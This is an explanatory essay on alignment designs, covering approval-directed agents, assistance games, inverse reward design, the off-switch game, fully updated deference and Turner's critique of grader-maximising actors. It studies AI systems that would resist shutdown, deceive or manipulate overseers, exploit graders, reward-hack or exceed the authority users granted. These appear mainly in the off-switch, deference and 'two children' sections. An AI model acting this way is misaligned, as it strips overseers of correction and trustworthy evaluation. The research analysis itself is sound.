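*Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) defends the central idea without relying on iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), Christiano's method of strengthening the overseer. It builds on an argument from Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). An agent that plans to get a good evaluation from a person in the future has a reason to deceive or brainwash her. If the agent instead judges its plans by what she would think of them now, a plan to brainwash her gets a low score and the agent drops it.

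Byrnes thinks that human pride already works like this. Someone who takes pride in being honest and admires another person for prizing honesty would love that person's approval, but wouldn't want to get it by a trick. While still considering the trick, they imagine the admired person's reaction, and the thought puts them off. If people can work this way, the arrangement is at least compatible with general intelligence, though Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to build it. A commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted from what is actually good. The same question applies to an AI system's prediction of its overseer's approval.

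Byrnes and Demski both consider predicting the overseer's approval a central unsolved problem. Even one person considers several plans per second, or millions per year, so Byrnes estimates that useful AI work would need billions or trillions of evaluations. A trained model therefore has to stand in for the overseer, and somebody has to know what happens when its judgments differ from hers. Li and Zhao (2026) give a reason to expect such differences in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*. They argue that harm from an agent's action depends on whether the action exceeds the authority the user granted, and that the text the model sees doesn't contain this information. Deleting a folder, for example, may be what one user asked for but a disaster for another. They report that models with safety training learned surface patterns instead of intent, and that even frontier models without such training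 exceeded their authority in ordinary use. Their evidence concerns models that learned to refuse unsafe requests, so it doesn't directly test a model of approval. But a model of approval would also need to know what the user had authorised, and if it guessed wrong, even a system that fails gracefully could delete a folder the user needed.

### What the ratings have to express

Even an overseer with excellent judgment can cause bad decisions by rating actions in the wrong way. In Christiano's example, an agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. It believes the overseer knows whether the bridge will collapse. Suppose the alternative is a detour. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour has 0.01, so the agent crosses. These ratings lead it to choose the action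 most likely to be best, regardless of how bad a collapse would be.

Now suppose she rates the detour 0.995 whatever the state of the bridge:

| Way of rating | Action | Bridge holds (99%) | Bridge collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| All or nothing | Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Graded | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Graded | Detour | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

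The agent now takes the detour. If *p* is the chance of collapse and the detour's rating is 1 − *c*, it takes the detour whenever *p* is greater than *c*. With a rating of 0.995, it crosses if the risk is below 0.5% and takes the detour if the risk is higher. By choosing that rating, the overseer has in effect decided that a collapse is 200 times as bad as an unnecessary detour. If she had rated the detour 0.98, only slightly lower, the agent would have crossed.

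Few people can be this precise. Because a bridge collapse takes up the bottom of the scale, she has to fit the differences between a quick trip and a slow one into a narrow band near the top. She also has to keep the scale consistent across decisions that have nothing to do with bridges.

Christiano also suggests judging the decision by what the agent knew. The overseer would then rate crossing highly only if the agent knew the bridge was safe, even if she knows it would have held. She doesn't need such fine numbers for this, but she has to set aside her own knowledge and find out what the agent was thinking and which possibilities it considered. Christiano recommends combining both approaches. To make the agent's thinking accessible, he would give the overseer more time and resources, or have her approve only of internal changes that people can still understand.

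The person rating an action also has to decide who to assume will continue the task afterwards. According to *MONA* (2025), which describes a way of training on such ratings, it is safer for her to ask whether the action would help her complete the task herself. If she assumes that the agent will continue, she may unknowingly give a high rating to the first step of a reward hack.

### Whether goals return inside the agent

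Predicting a thoughtful person's judgment is hard, and an agent might treat accurate prediction as a goal. For instance, it could run a calculation because the result will improve its prediction. IssaRice records the worry that such goal-seeking parts could eventually overpower the approval-directed system around them.

Christiano proposes that the agent choose its internal steps by approval as well. It runs a calculation because the overseer would rate that decision highly. To predict what the engineer would think of a cache, the agent might measure how long each part of the script takes, since she would endorse that. It wouldn't read her private messages, although they might help it predict her opinion. Christiano thinks this could work better than maximising her approval directly. Suppose she would wrongly give a high rating to some action she doesn't understand. An agent that searches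 for high ratings might find that action, but she wouldn't approve of the search that leads to it.

An agent guided by approval cannot check every step, because checking whether the overseer would approve of moving a number from one part of the processor to another itself requires moving numbers. At that level the program just executes the next instruction. Simple heuristics work the same way. The designer or the agent may have picked a heuristic because it tends to produce approved actions, but the agent follows it without considering approval. Christiano points out that goal-directed programs also execute some instructions without reference to the goal.

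His answer relies on approved steps adding up to approved behaviour, which he expects if the overseer is coherent. In a critique of Christiano's work published by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes a closely related assumption. He describes a system whose parts each carry out a small piece of an advanced optimisation method. No part understands the method, so none can tell whether the system is using it for good or evil. A system of well-behaved parts can therefore behave badly as a whole. An overseer who rates one tiny step at a time could be in the same position as those parts, but one who rates larger steps gives the agent more room to plan within each step. IssaRice notes a similar problem with Christiano's claim that the agent can't trick its overseer through a series of steps unless each step earns approval. This protection depends on what counts as a single action, and Christiano sometimes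 counts something as large as "help me stay in control" as one.

Whether a system is approval-directed also depends on how developers build it. In 2014 Christiano doubted that developers could produce an approval-directed agent by searching through many possible agents and judging them only by their behaviour in tests. Agents that earned approval in the tests might not seek it elsewhere. He later thought that such a search, or the usual way of training neural networks, could probably work. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) explains that this is possible because approval scores a single step, so it is compatible with an agent that never looks beyond that step. But a far-sighted agent can also score well on single steps, so developers would have to verify which kind they had. In his original essay Christiano wrote that whether an intelligent approval-directed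 agent could exist without internal goals was probably the most important question for further work.

### Other designs without goals

Christiano's agent is one of several alternatives. Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, argues that researchers had long assumed, often implicitly, that a superintelligent system must maximise some function over the long-term future. Coherence arguments apply to agents that already have preferences, but a program can choose actions without having any. Shah still thinks superintelligent systems will probably be goal-directed by default, because they are economically efficient. But economic pressure doesn't rule out the alternatives, as a theorem would have, so people can respond to it with a better design.

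Besides corrigible systems, he suggests one that follows spoken instructions with common sense. It wouldn't stop its user from giving it a new task that interferes with the old one, because it would understand that she doesn't want to be stopped. Another possibility is a collection of limited services. One might spend an hour producing a plan, and another might spend an hour carrying out the next step and leave instructions for whoever continues. A service could still pursue a goal within its hour, but it wouldn't optimise over the long term.

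Designers could rewrite any of these as a goal, such as following orders without doing anything people would consider crazy. Shah doesn't want them to, because a slight error in that goal could again be disastrous. He hopes instead to build the desired behaviour into the way the system reasons, but admits he doesn't know how. In a comment on his post, Adrià Garriga-Alonso offers logic programs as a familiar example, since they just try to prove or disprove a statement. Shah agrees, but points out that using such a program to find the action that maximises some function would produce goal-directed behaviour.

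Wei Dai, another commenter, was about equally pessimistic about both approaches. He argued that goal-directed agents already have a body of theory, which might one day let researchers reason rigorously about their safety. In his view, these agents are also efficient without extra work, while the alternatives have to be made both efficient and safe. Competition may then push the alternatives back towards pursuing goals. He also argued that designs that keep people in the loop inherit human weaknesses, including changing values, vulnerability to manipulation and failures to cooperate.

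Shah mostly agreed that these were advantages, but he gave them less weight. He preferred a formal solution in principle but doubted there was time for one, so he would settle for an informal one that worked well enough. A system that might cause a catastrophe is also less efficient than it looks, though developers might underestimate the danger or build it anyway in a race. He pointed out that goals have to come from people too, so human weaknesses can also affect them. Wei Dai answered that a goal could refer to idealised people, and that real people might become corrupted before they could defer to their idealised selves. Shah accepted that a goal-directed system could avoid this problem and that it wasn't clear whether the alternatives could. He also agreed that agents without goals are confusing to reason about, and called this the biggest drawback of trying to build them.

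Economic pressure has so far worked roughly as both men expected. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that a language model that has only learned to imitate human text isn't goal-directed. Developers typically make it goal-directed afterwards by training it to follow instructions and produce responses that people prefer. Even without this training, a user can get goal-directed behaviour by writing a goal into the prompt, because the model then produces what a person with that goal would probably have written. The paper nevertheless recommends restricting agency, and argues that removing any one of its components, such as goal-directedness, would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

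*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more doubtful about how much such a change would achieve. It suggests that agents that care about their own actions as well as the results might still tend to choose options that give them more power, provided we know nothing about what else they want. In Christiano's proposal, the designers would know something about what the agent wants, namely that its preferences should match the overseer's ratings, but the protection against power-seeking would be only as good as that match.

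## The case for a goal the system must learn

An approval-directed agent depends on an accurate model of its overseer's judgment, and a system with a fixed objective depends on a correct formula. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell proposes a middle position with three principles: the machine's only purpose is to realise human values, it starts out uncertain about what those values are, and it learns about them from the choices people make.

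The system's purpose stays the same, but its idea of what that purpose requires changes with the evidence. A household robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. She doesn't need to be able to state her preferences for the robot to learn them. As Russell points out, people can hear the difference between "cat" and "cut" without being able to write down the acoustic rule.

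Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the reward a person enters, while Russell treats that reward as evidence about what she prefers. A robot that got her to enter the highest score every time would spoil this evidence and gain nothing. It would also gain nothing by changing what she wants, if its target is her original preferences.

Uncertainty about the objective matters only if the system can learn more. If there is an even chance that the engineer with the slow script minds extra memory use, a system that can't find out will act just like one that is sure she minds half as much. But if the system can ask her, it may be worth asking before using the memory.

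### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the three principles into a game for a person and a robot. At each step *t* both of them act, and both receive the same reward:

shared reward = R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*)

Here *s* is the state of the world, *a*ᴴ is the person's action, *a*ᴿ is the robot's action, and *θ* describes what the person wants. Only she knows *θ*. The two try to maximise the expected sum of *γ*ᵗR over all steps, where *γ* is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. This gives the robot a reason to learn *θ* and the person a reason to teach it. Researchers now usually call such problems assistance games.

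The older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function by watching someone who acts as if the robot weren't there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that acting this way is generally a poor way to teach. In their example, a person makes two items, choosing between paperclips and staples, while the robot watches. Each paperclip is worth *θ* to her and each staple 1 − *θ*. The robot can then make 90 of either item or 50 of each.

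Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Working only for herself, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. From that choice, a robot that initially considered every *θ* equally likely would conclude that *θ* was below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 at first, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

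They also prove that the robot can play optimally using only the current state and its present beliefs about *θ*, so it needn't remember the whole history. This simplifies the problem a great deal, but finding the best strategy is still too slow for most realistic tasks.

### A written objective as evidence

A designer who has already written an objective can still use this approach. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, have the system treat the written reward as a clue to what its author meant. They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that work well in the situations she has in mind:

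P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(*β* × *V*)

*V* is the true reward that a system following the written one would be expected to earn in those situations. The number *β* represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. The system then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The last term represents the probabilities the system assigned before it received the written reward. The calculation takes a lot of computation because the system has to compare the written reward with others the designer could have written, and solve a separate planning problem for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used approximations.

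"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method on a grid called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. In one version of the test, her reward gives 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. She forgets that lava exists, and the map she has in mind contains none, but lava covers 5% of the squares on the test map. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through it. A robot that uses inverse reward design treats the written reward as unreliable evidence about lava, because any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the original map.

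Being unsure about the value of lava isn't enough to keep a robot out of it. Suppose the robot thinks crossing lava could bring a reward of −10, 0 or 10, each with equal probability. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward will take a short cut across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the lowest reward among several samples from its beliefs. It then went around the lava, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. It did less well when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

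The same reasoning could help with BlueDot's version of the slow script. If the person who wrote the formula was thinking only of scripts that train a model, the system can learn very little from her formula about copying the reference weights. A cautious system would avoid copying them or ask her about it.

But a robot that plans for the worst also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer follow-up questions. Their method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can represent, and that designers' errors are random rather than systematic. In Lavaland, researchers chose the possible rewards and the features. An AI system working on an ordinary computer would first have to recognise that copying weights is a different kind of action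 from training.

### Learning from comparisons

Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a reward function. A reward model learns from such choices. It gives each output a score *r*, and a logistic function turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If two scores are equal, the probability that a person prefers either option is 50%. A difference of 1 raises the probability for the higher-scored option to 73%, 2 to 88% and 4 to 98%. During training, an algorithm adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. If engineers prefer one version of the script to another in 88 of 100 comparisons, the model should score it about 2 points higher. Adding 5 to every score would not change the probabilities, because they depend only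 on the differences between scores.

The formula treats disagreement as noise that is most common when two outputs are nearly equal. It can't separate a real advantage from a mistake that most people make. If 88% of reviewers choose the slower script because its explanation sounds confident, that script gets the 2-point lead. A system trained hard on the scores can exploit these mistakes. For outputs that people can't judge at all, Leike and colleagues suggest training other systems to help with the evaluation, an approach they call recursive reward modelling.

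Reward modelling follows Russell's third principle by treating people's choices as evidence of what they want. But it usually drops the second, that the system should start out uncertain about what they want, because training maximises the learned score as though it were correct. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on highly rated single responses discourages an assistant from asking questions or hedging. In an assistance game, the assistant's success depends on what the user actually wants, so asking can be worth the delay, and fooling the user into giving a high rating does not increase the assistant's reward.

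### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studied whether uncertainty would also make a system accept being switched off. In the game, a robot considering an action can take it without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action to her and let her decide.

Suppose a system could speed up the slow script by deleting some old files. Deleting them is worth 10 if the engineer doesn't need them and −20 if she does, and the system assigns a probability of 0.6 to her not needing them. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Switching off is worth 0. If the system defers to an engineer who never makes mistakes, she allows the good deletion and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The system defers because the engineer knows whether she needs the files, which it can only estimate.

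Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. She sometimes blocks a good deletion and sometimes allows a bad one:

value of deferring = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

This is better than switching off as long as *e* is below about 0.43. The result changes as the system becomes more confident that she doesn't need the files:

| Confidence that deletion is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Defers if *e* is below |
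|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 0.43 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 − 12*e* | 0.33 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | 0.095 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 0.020 |

When the system is 95% confident in the deletion, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring to an engineer who is wrong one time in ten is worth 8.45, so the system acts and she can no longer stop it. If the system is completely certain, it acts alone whenever there is any chance that she will make a mistake.

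Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does better by bypassing a perfectly rational person, and does strictly worse if its action could turn out either good or bad. This result gives the robot no reason to accept a shutdown unrelated to the action's value, such as one caused by lightning.

They also derive a formula for a person who makes errors, when the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

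incentive to defer = *σ*² × *g* − |*μ*| × P(correction)

The term *g* is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises. A correction means that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot defers if its incentive to do so is positive. It is more willing to defer when it is uncertain or the human has good judgment, and less willing when it has a strong opinion about the action. In one example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

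Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so designers can't solve the problem just by making the system more uncertain. A robot that is too uncertain asks about things it should know or misses good options, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. If the robot is too certain, people can't correct it.

Later versions of the game add detail about what each side knows. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that the robot never disables the switch when the person is perfectly rational. When she is less rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. But *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI system with private information sometimes avoids shutdown even when the person it is helping is perfectly rational.

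For example, suppose a change to a program is worth 3 unless it needs a certain software library and the engineer's server is old, in which case it's worth −5. Only the system knows whether the change needs the library, only the engineer knows whether her server is old, and each has a 50% chance of being true. If the system always asks, she rejects every change when her server is old, because those changes are worth −1 on average, and the overall average is 1.5. If the system asks only when the change needs the library and otherwise goes ahead, the average is 2.25. Letting the system explain itself fully would remove the conflict here, but *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that limited communication can make an AI system defer less.

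### Fully updated deference

The table also shows why critics doubt that uncertainty can keep a system under control. In the table, the system can learn whether the engineer needs the files only from her decision. A system that can read her messages or study how she has used the files before may go from 60% to 99% confidence without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

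MIRI made this into a general objection, which it calls the problem of fully updated deference. Its article *updated deference* describes a system that is unsure which of several goals is correct and believes that people know. Suppose there are three equally likely goals, and the best outcome for each is worthless under the other two. If the system guesses, it can expect a third of the possible value. If people would achieve half of it without the system, letting them switch it off is better than guessing. The case for deference compares only these two options, but the system could also refuse to shut down, watch people until it knows which goal is correct, and then pursue that goal. If it is more capable than they are, this might achieve nearly all of the possible value.

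A system that expects to learn the correct goal later has a reason to resist shutdown, because it couldn't use what it learned if it were off. MIRI doesn't think designers can avoid this by making the correct goal impossible to discover. If the system can't learn anything about the goal from human behaviour, it can't learn anything from an attempt to press the switch either. The system will eventually average over whatever uncertainty remains and act as though it had a fixed objective. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its learning rule, just as a system with a fixed objective would protect that objective.

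This matters mainly because the rule can lead to the wrong goal. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a system that learns people's favourite colour but wrongly believes they want the universe filled with paperclips. When they try to switch it off, it asks for their favourite colour. They say red, so it makes red paperclips. Their answer resolves its uncertainty about the colour but does not correct its mistake about the paperclips.

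Russell replied that such a system must have started with absurd beliefs, giving some probability to a few colours of paperclip and none to anything people actually want. With a broad enough range of possible goals, the system would move gradually towards the truth, and while it was still uncertain it would act cautiously and ask permission. Russell doesn't object to letting it keep watching if that is guaranteed to be harmless. If it might block a railway line while it watches, the usual reason to defer applies. If the learned goal were only slightly wrong, so that pursuing it gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than without the system.

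Yudkowsky answered that the system can stop deferring before it is certain, as soon as it expects that further evidence won't be worth gathering. He thinks any learning rule people currently know how to write down would leave the system's average estimate far from human values at that point. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* traces the disagreement to whether the system could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing can correct.

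Russell's 99.9% measures the value people receive, so it assumes the outcome is good. If it measured the share of situations the system rates correctly, the result could be very different. In Cross and colleagues' work, a single wrong rating could lead a strong optimiser to the worst outcome. A learning system would have to avoid errors in the situations it would choose to bring about, many of which people may never have faced.

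Russell also objected to the claim that learning a goal merely moves the problem of specifying values to the choice of a learning rule. By the same logic, he argued, an algorithm for square roots would be no better than guessing them. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule for learning values is probably much simpler than a full description of them. But although a correct rule would produce a system people never need to correct, finding one wouldn't make a system with a faulty rule accept correction.

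Some defenders accept that a well-informed system would sometimes refuse to be switched off and don't consider this a fault, since loving parents wouldn't carry out every wish of an angry toddler either. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell showing that when people aren't perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions. A system with a long future would also have every reason to learn carefully. If it expected to operate for a billion years, spending a thousand of them on one question would be worthwhile for even a small chance of a much better result. This is a good defense if the system interprets the evidence correctly, but otherwise the extra thousand years could make it more confident in the same mistake.

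Researchers have also looked for ways to make an agent willing to shut down without relying on its uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* describes Thornley's proposal for an agent that, however much it knew, would have no preference between being switched off early and continuing to run. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two ideas. Besides uncertainty, its title refers to incomplete preferences, which leave some options unranked, and non-Archimedean utilities, under which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another.

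### Mistakes about the person

All these designs need a model that connects what people want to what they do. Russell concedes that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, so their actions don't always reflect their values. For example, a system that assumed both players in a chess game were choosing well would wrongly conclude that the loser had wanted to lose.

In the off-switch example, such a mistake can make the system act when it should ask. Suppose the system is 95% confident and the engineer errs 5% of the time. Deferring is worth 8.975, so the system should ask. If it thinks she errs 20% of the time, it values deferring at only 7.4 and deletes the files. A low opinion of her judgment would also make it discount her objections, which are the evidence most likely to correct that opinion.

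*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) questions the original results because they assume that the system has been set up correctly to learn what a person wants. The paper argues that a first version of an advanced system will probably contain errors, so people need to be able to redirect it even then. It therefore lets the system's reward function differ from the person's.

More data doesn't necessarily show what someone wants, because different preferences can produce the same behaviour. Someone who loses a chess game may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. To tell which, the system needs an assumption about how well people play, which it can't get from the moves alone. It could ask the player, but then it would have to assume how honest and self-aware people are. These assumptions may be easy to get roughly right for chess, since hardly anyone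 tries to lose, but they are harder to get right for someone who says she wants to stop working late and keeps doing it.

Even a person who acts perfectly may fail to make her goal clear. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot that helps someone build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the first shape requires her to place a block at the side, while the second allows either the side or the top. She wants the first shape and places a block at the side. The robot assumes that anyone building the second shape would choose the side half the time. If it began with a 20% belief in the first shape, its new belief is:

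0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The robot still thinks the second shape is more likely, so it adds the last block on top and builds the wrong shape. She couldn't have prevented this, because placing her block on top would have been even stronger evidence for the second shape. Whenever the robot's initial belief in her goal is below a third, no move she can make will correct that belief.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac change how the robot interprets her. Someone who wanted the second shape and knew the robot was watching would place a block on top, because nobody could misread that. So the robot takes a block at the side to mean the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a narrow class of games the robot identifies the goal this way in one step, whatever it believed at first. They tested the method only on a simple building task. Other researchers have objected that such a robot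 may go wrong if the person isn't trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it is at least more responsive to her actions, which gives her more control.

When a system serves several people, it also has to decide how much weight to give each person's preferences. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, point out that people might misrepresent what they want, as voters sometimes do. If a robot will maximise the total benefit to a group, a member can gain by acting as though her preference were stronger or different. Fickinger and colleagues study a game in which people first demonstrate their preferences by choosing among options for themselves. This discourages lying, because a person who wants to mislead the robot has to accept an option she likes less.

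### Assistance games beyond toy problems

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only on small grids with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person has a house in mind, and an assistant that can't see the plan helps her build it. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each player has over 20,000 possible actions. Both gain a point for each correct change and lose one for each incorrect change. Some jobs, such as digging a foundation, require little knowledge of the plan, while adding the final decorations requires a lot.

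They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, the assistant usually placed blocks in the wrong spot and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from deciding how to help. One neural network predicts rewards and the person's next actions, and a search program uses these predictions to compare possible moves. They tested each assistant on 1,000 rounds with new houses and a simulated person, who had been trained to imitate human players:

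| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Basic PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated person did 21% less work and completed more of the house. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated the assistant nearly as helpful as a human expert and much more helpful than one trained by imitation, a method similar to the early stages of language-model training. The AssistanceZero assistant also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one block, it removed the others at that height.

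This result is strong evidence that a system can act usefully while it is uncertain about an enormous number of possible goals. It is weaker evidence about how such a system would handle an off switch or a wrong model of people. Nobody had a reason to switch the assistant off, and it had no way to resist. The houses in training and testing came from the same collection, so the assistant's expectations about likely goals were accurate. A house plan is also much easier to score than most human preferences.

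Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models, including programming assistants, with assistance games instead of reinforcement learning from human feedback. For a programming assistant, *θ* could be a set of tests that the finished code should pass, which the user knows how to judge but hasn't written down. An assistant working on the slow script would then have a reason to ask whether memory use matters before choosing a cache.

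*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* points out that the usual way of training neural networks has no obvious place to insert uncertainty about what people want. Russell answered that this difficulty applies only to deep learning, and that future systems may combine deep learning with methods designers can program directly, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does with search. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero and likewise uses search, planning explicitly over predicted rewards. A language model trained in an assistance game wouldn't necessarily contain anything like this search. It might learn to ask questions because asking scored well in training, then stop asking in situations that training didn't cover.

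## The case against making evaluations the system's aim

Turner thinks that any system whose aim is a high evaluation, including an approval-directed agent, has a flaw that better ratings won't fix. In several essays from 2022, he describes an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which scores them. Suppose a designer wants an AI system to make diamonds. She builds a grader that estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce, and trains the actor until its only aim is a high score.

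Making diamonds will often be the best way to get a high evaluation. But if some plan would fool the grader into returning an enormous number, the actor will prefer that plan, and it has every reason to look for one. It wouldn't think of this as cheating, because it cares about evaluations of diamonds rather than diamonds themselves. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner compares the design to building a machine that cares only about toasters, then arranging the world so that it can't get toasters without making diamonds. Such an arrangement might be possible, but he would rather build a machine that cares about diamonds.

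Turner also denies that wanting high marks for diamonds is nearly the same as wanting diamonds. He expects that two people obsessed with diamonds, one with pink ones and the other with white ones, would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but that an actor that wanted high marks would not.

### Why a wider search makes this worse

Anyone who picks the highest-rated of many options tends to pick one whose rating is too high, a problem called the optimiser's curse. Suppose one plan in a million fools the grader into giving it a higher mark than any plan could earn on merit. Someone who considers three random plans has a 0.0003% chance of finding one that does this. With a million plans the chance is 63%, and with ten million it is over 99.99%. An actor with ten possible actions at each of eight steps has 100 million plans to choose from. A clever actor can also study how the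 grader works instead of searching at random.

This differs from tampering because the actor doesn't have to change the grader. The grader doesn't even have to exist. The actor could be aiming for the rating Albert Einstein would give a plan after thinking about it for a while. Turner's argument therefore also applies to the agent that Demski and Byrnes discuss, which judges its plans by the overseer's present opinion, because a plan could still contain something that would fool her now. How likely this is depends on how many options the agent has. Turner accepts that the problem should be mild for an approval-directed agent with a small set of possible actions. But if an action can be three paragraphs of English, he expects a smart agent to find actions that exploit the overseer.

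### The two children

Turner's main example is a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She can give him one of two motives. Evaluation-child wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be working hard and behaving well, while value-child wants to work hard and behave well.

At first the two children act alike. Evaluation-child imagines how his mother would rate each plan for the day and picks the one with the highest rating. But she has a crush on the gym teacher and would unknowingly rate a plan slightly higher if it involved being near the teacher. As her son gets to know her better, he spends less effort on schoolwork and more time around the gym. Once he is far cleverer than she is, he studies his model of her as if it were a computer program. He discovers that the model returns a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9 if he writes certain strange marks on a blackboard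 and tilts his head, so from then on he chooses that plan over schoolwork.

Value-child arrives at school and finds his friends talking about a video game. He predicts that he'll still be thinking about the game in his maths class and will learn less, so he asks one of them about a homework problem and walks away. He doesn't ask how anyone would rate this plan. He would rate it highly himself, but he found it only because he was trying to work hard. The marks on the blackboard wouldn't tempt him, since making them isn't hard work.

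Value-child can still make mistakes, though he isn't trying to be fooled. Someone who controls what he sees could fool him, and one desire could distort his judgment of what serves another, as when a person who wants a golden laptop tells himself that buying it will help the economy.

### What Turner accepts

Turner doesn't object to grading a system during training, because a trained system doesn't necessarily want its reward. A robot rewarded for putting away rubbish may end up with a rule such as "if there is rubbish nearby, plan to pick it up". Turner compares the training signal to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A developer could therefore use an imperfect grader to produce a system that cares about diamonds.

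He also doesn't object to planning or comparing a few plans. If he thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun, he is using a grader, but his aim is to have fun. He would have evaluation-child's problem only if his sole aim were to find the plan he would rate as the most fun. He concedes that nobody can fool a grader that gives 1 to one exact sequence of actions and 0 to everything else. But that grader is useful only to a designer who already knows what the system should do, and his argument is about systems that must find plans their designers couldn't have specified.

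He rejects a strategy with three steps: write a training signal that captures very accurately what people want, train the system on it, and get the system to care only about that signal. He considers the first and last steps extremely hard and all three unnecessary. He points out that human values didn't develop this way. People have learning systems in their brains that respond to rewards, but they grow up caring about friends and work, not about maximising the output of those systems.

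### A system that works against itself

Turner's broader objection is that the design violates what he calls the non-adversarial principle, which says that designers shouldn't build a computation that tries to defeat them, even if they expect to stop it. In this design, the actor tries to trick the grader, and the grader has to spend effort on not being tricked. Even if the grader always wins, the system spends effort on both sides of the contest, like a toaster with a small refrigerator inside that cools the bread while the toaster heats it.

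He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident that this will hold even if the grader is reasonably smarter. These are subjective estimates. He supports them by pointing out that researchers haven't found a grading rule that a superintelligent system could safely maximise, even for simple tasks such as planting flowers or moving a single strawberry. These tasks should be much easier if the complexity of human values were the main obstacle, so he infers that the difficulty lies in the design itself. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because moving a strawberry safely also means avoiding countless kinds of harm, and a rule that covered all of them would have to capture much of what humans value.

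### Shah's reply

Shah agrees that anyone who proposes an actor and a grader has to deal with this argument, but he thinks Turner compares a design that fails with one that has already succeeded. Any useful AI system has to be very selective about its plans. In nearly every proposal that Shah finds promising, people supply information about which plans are good, which can get distorted. The actor might trick the grader, or value-child's mother might instil slightly different values from the ones she had in mind. Shah argues that a fair comparison has to include both dangers, and that Turner left out the second.

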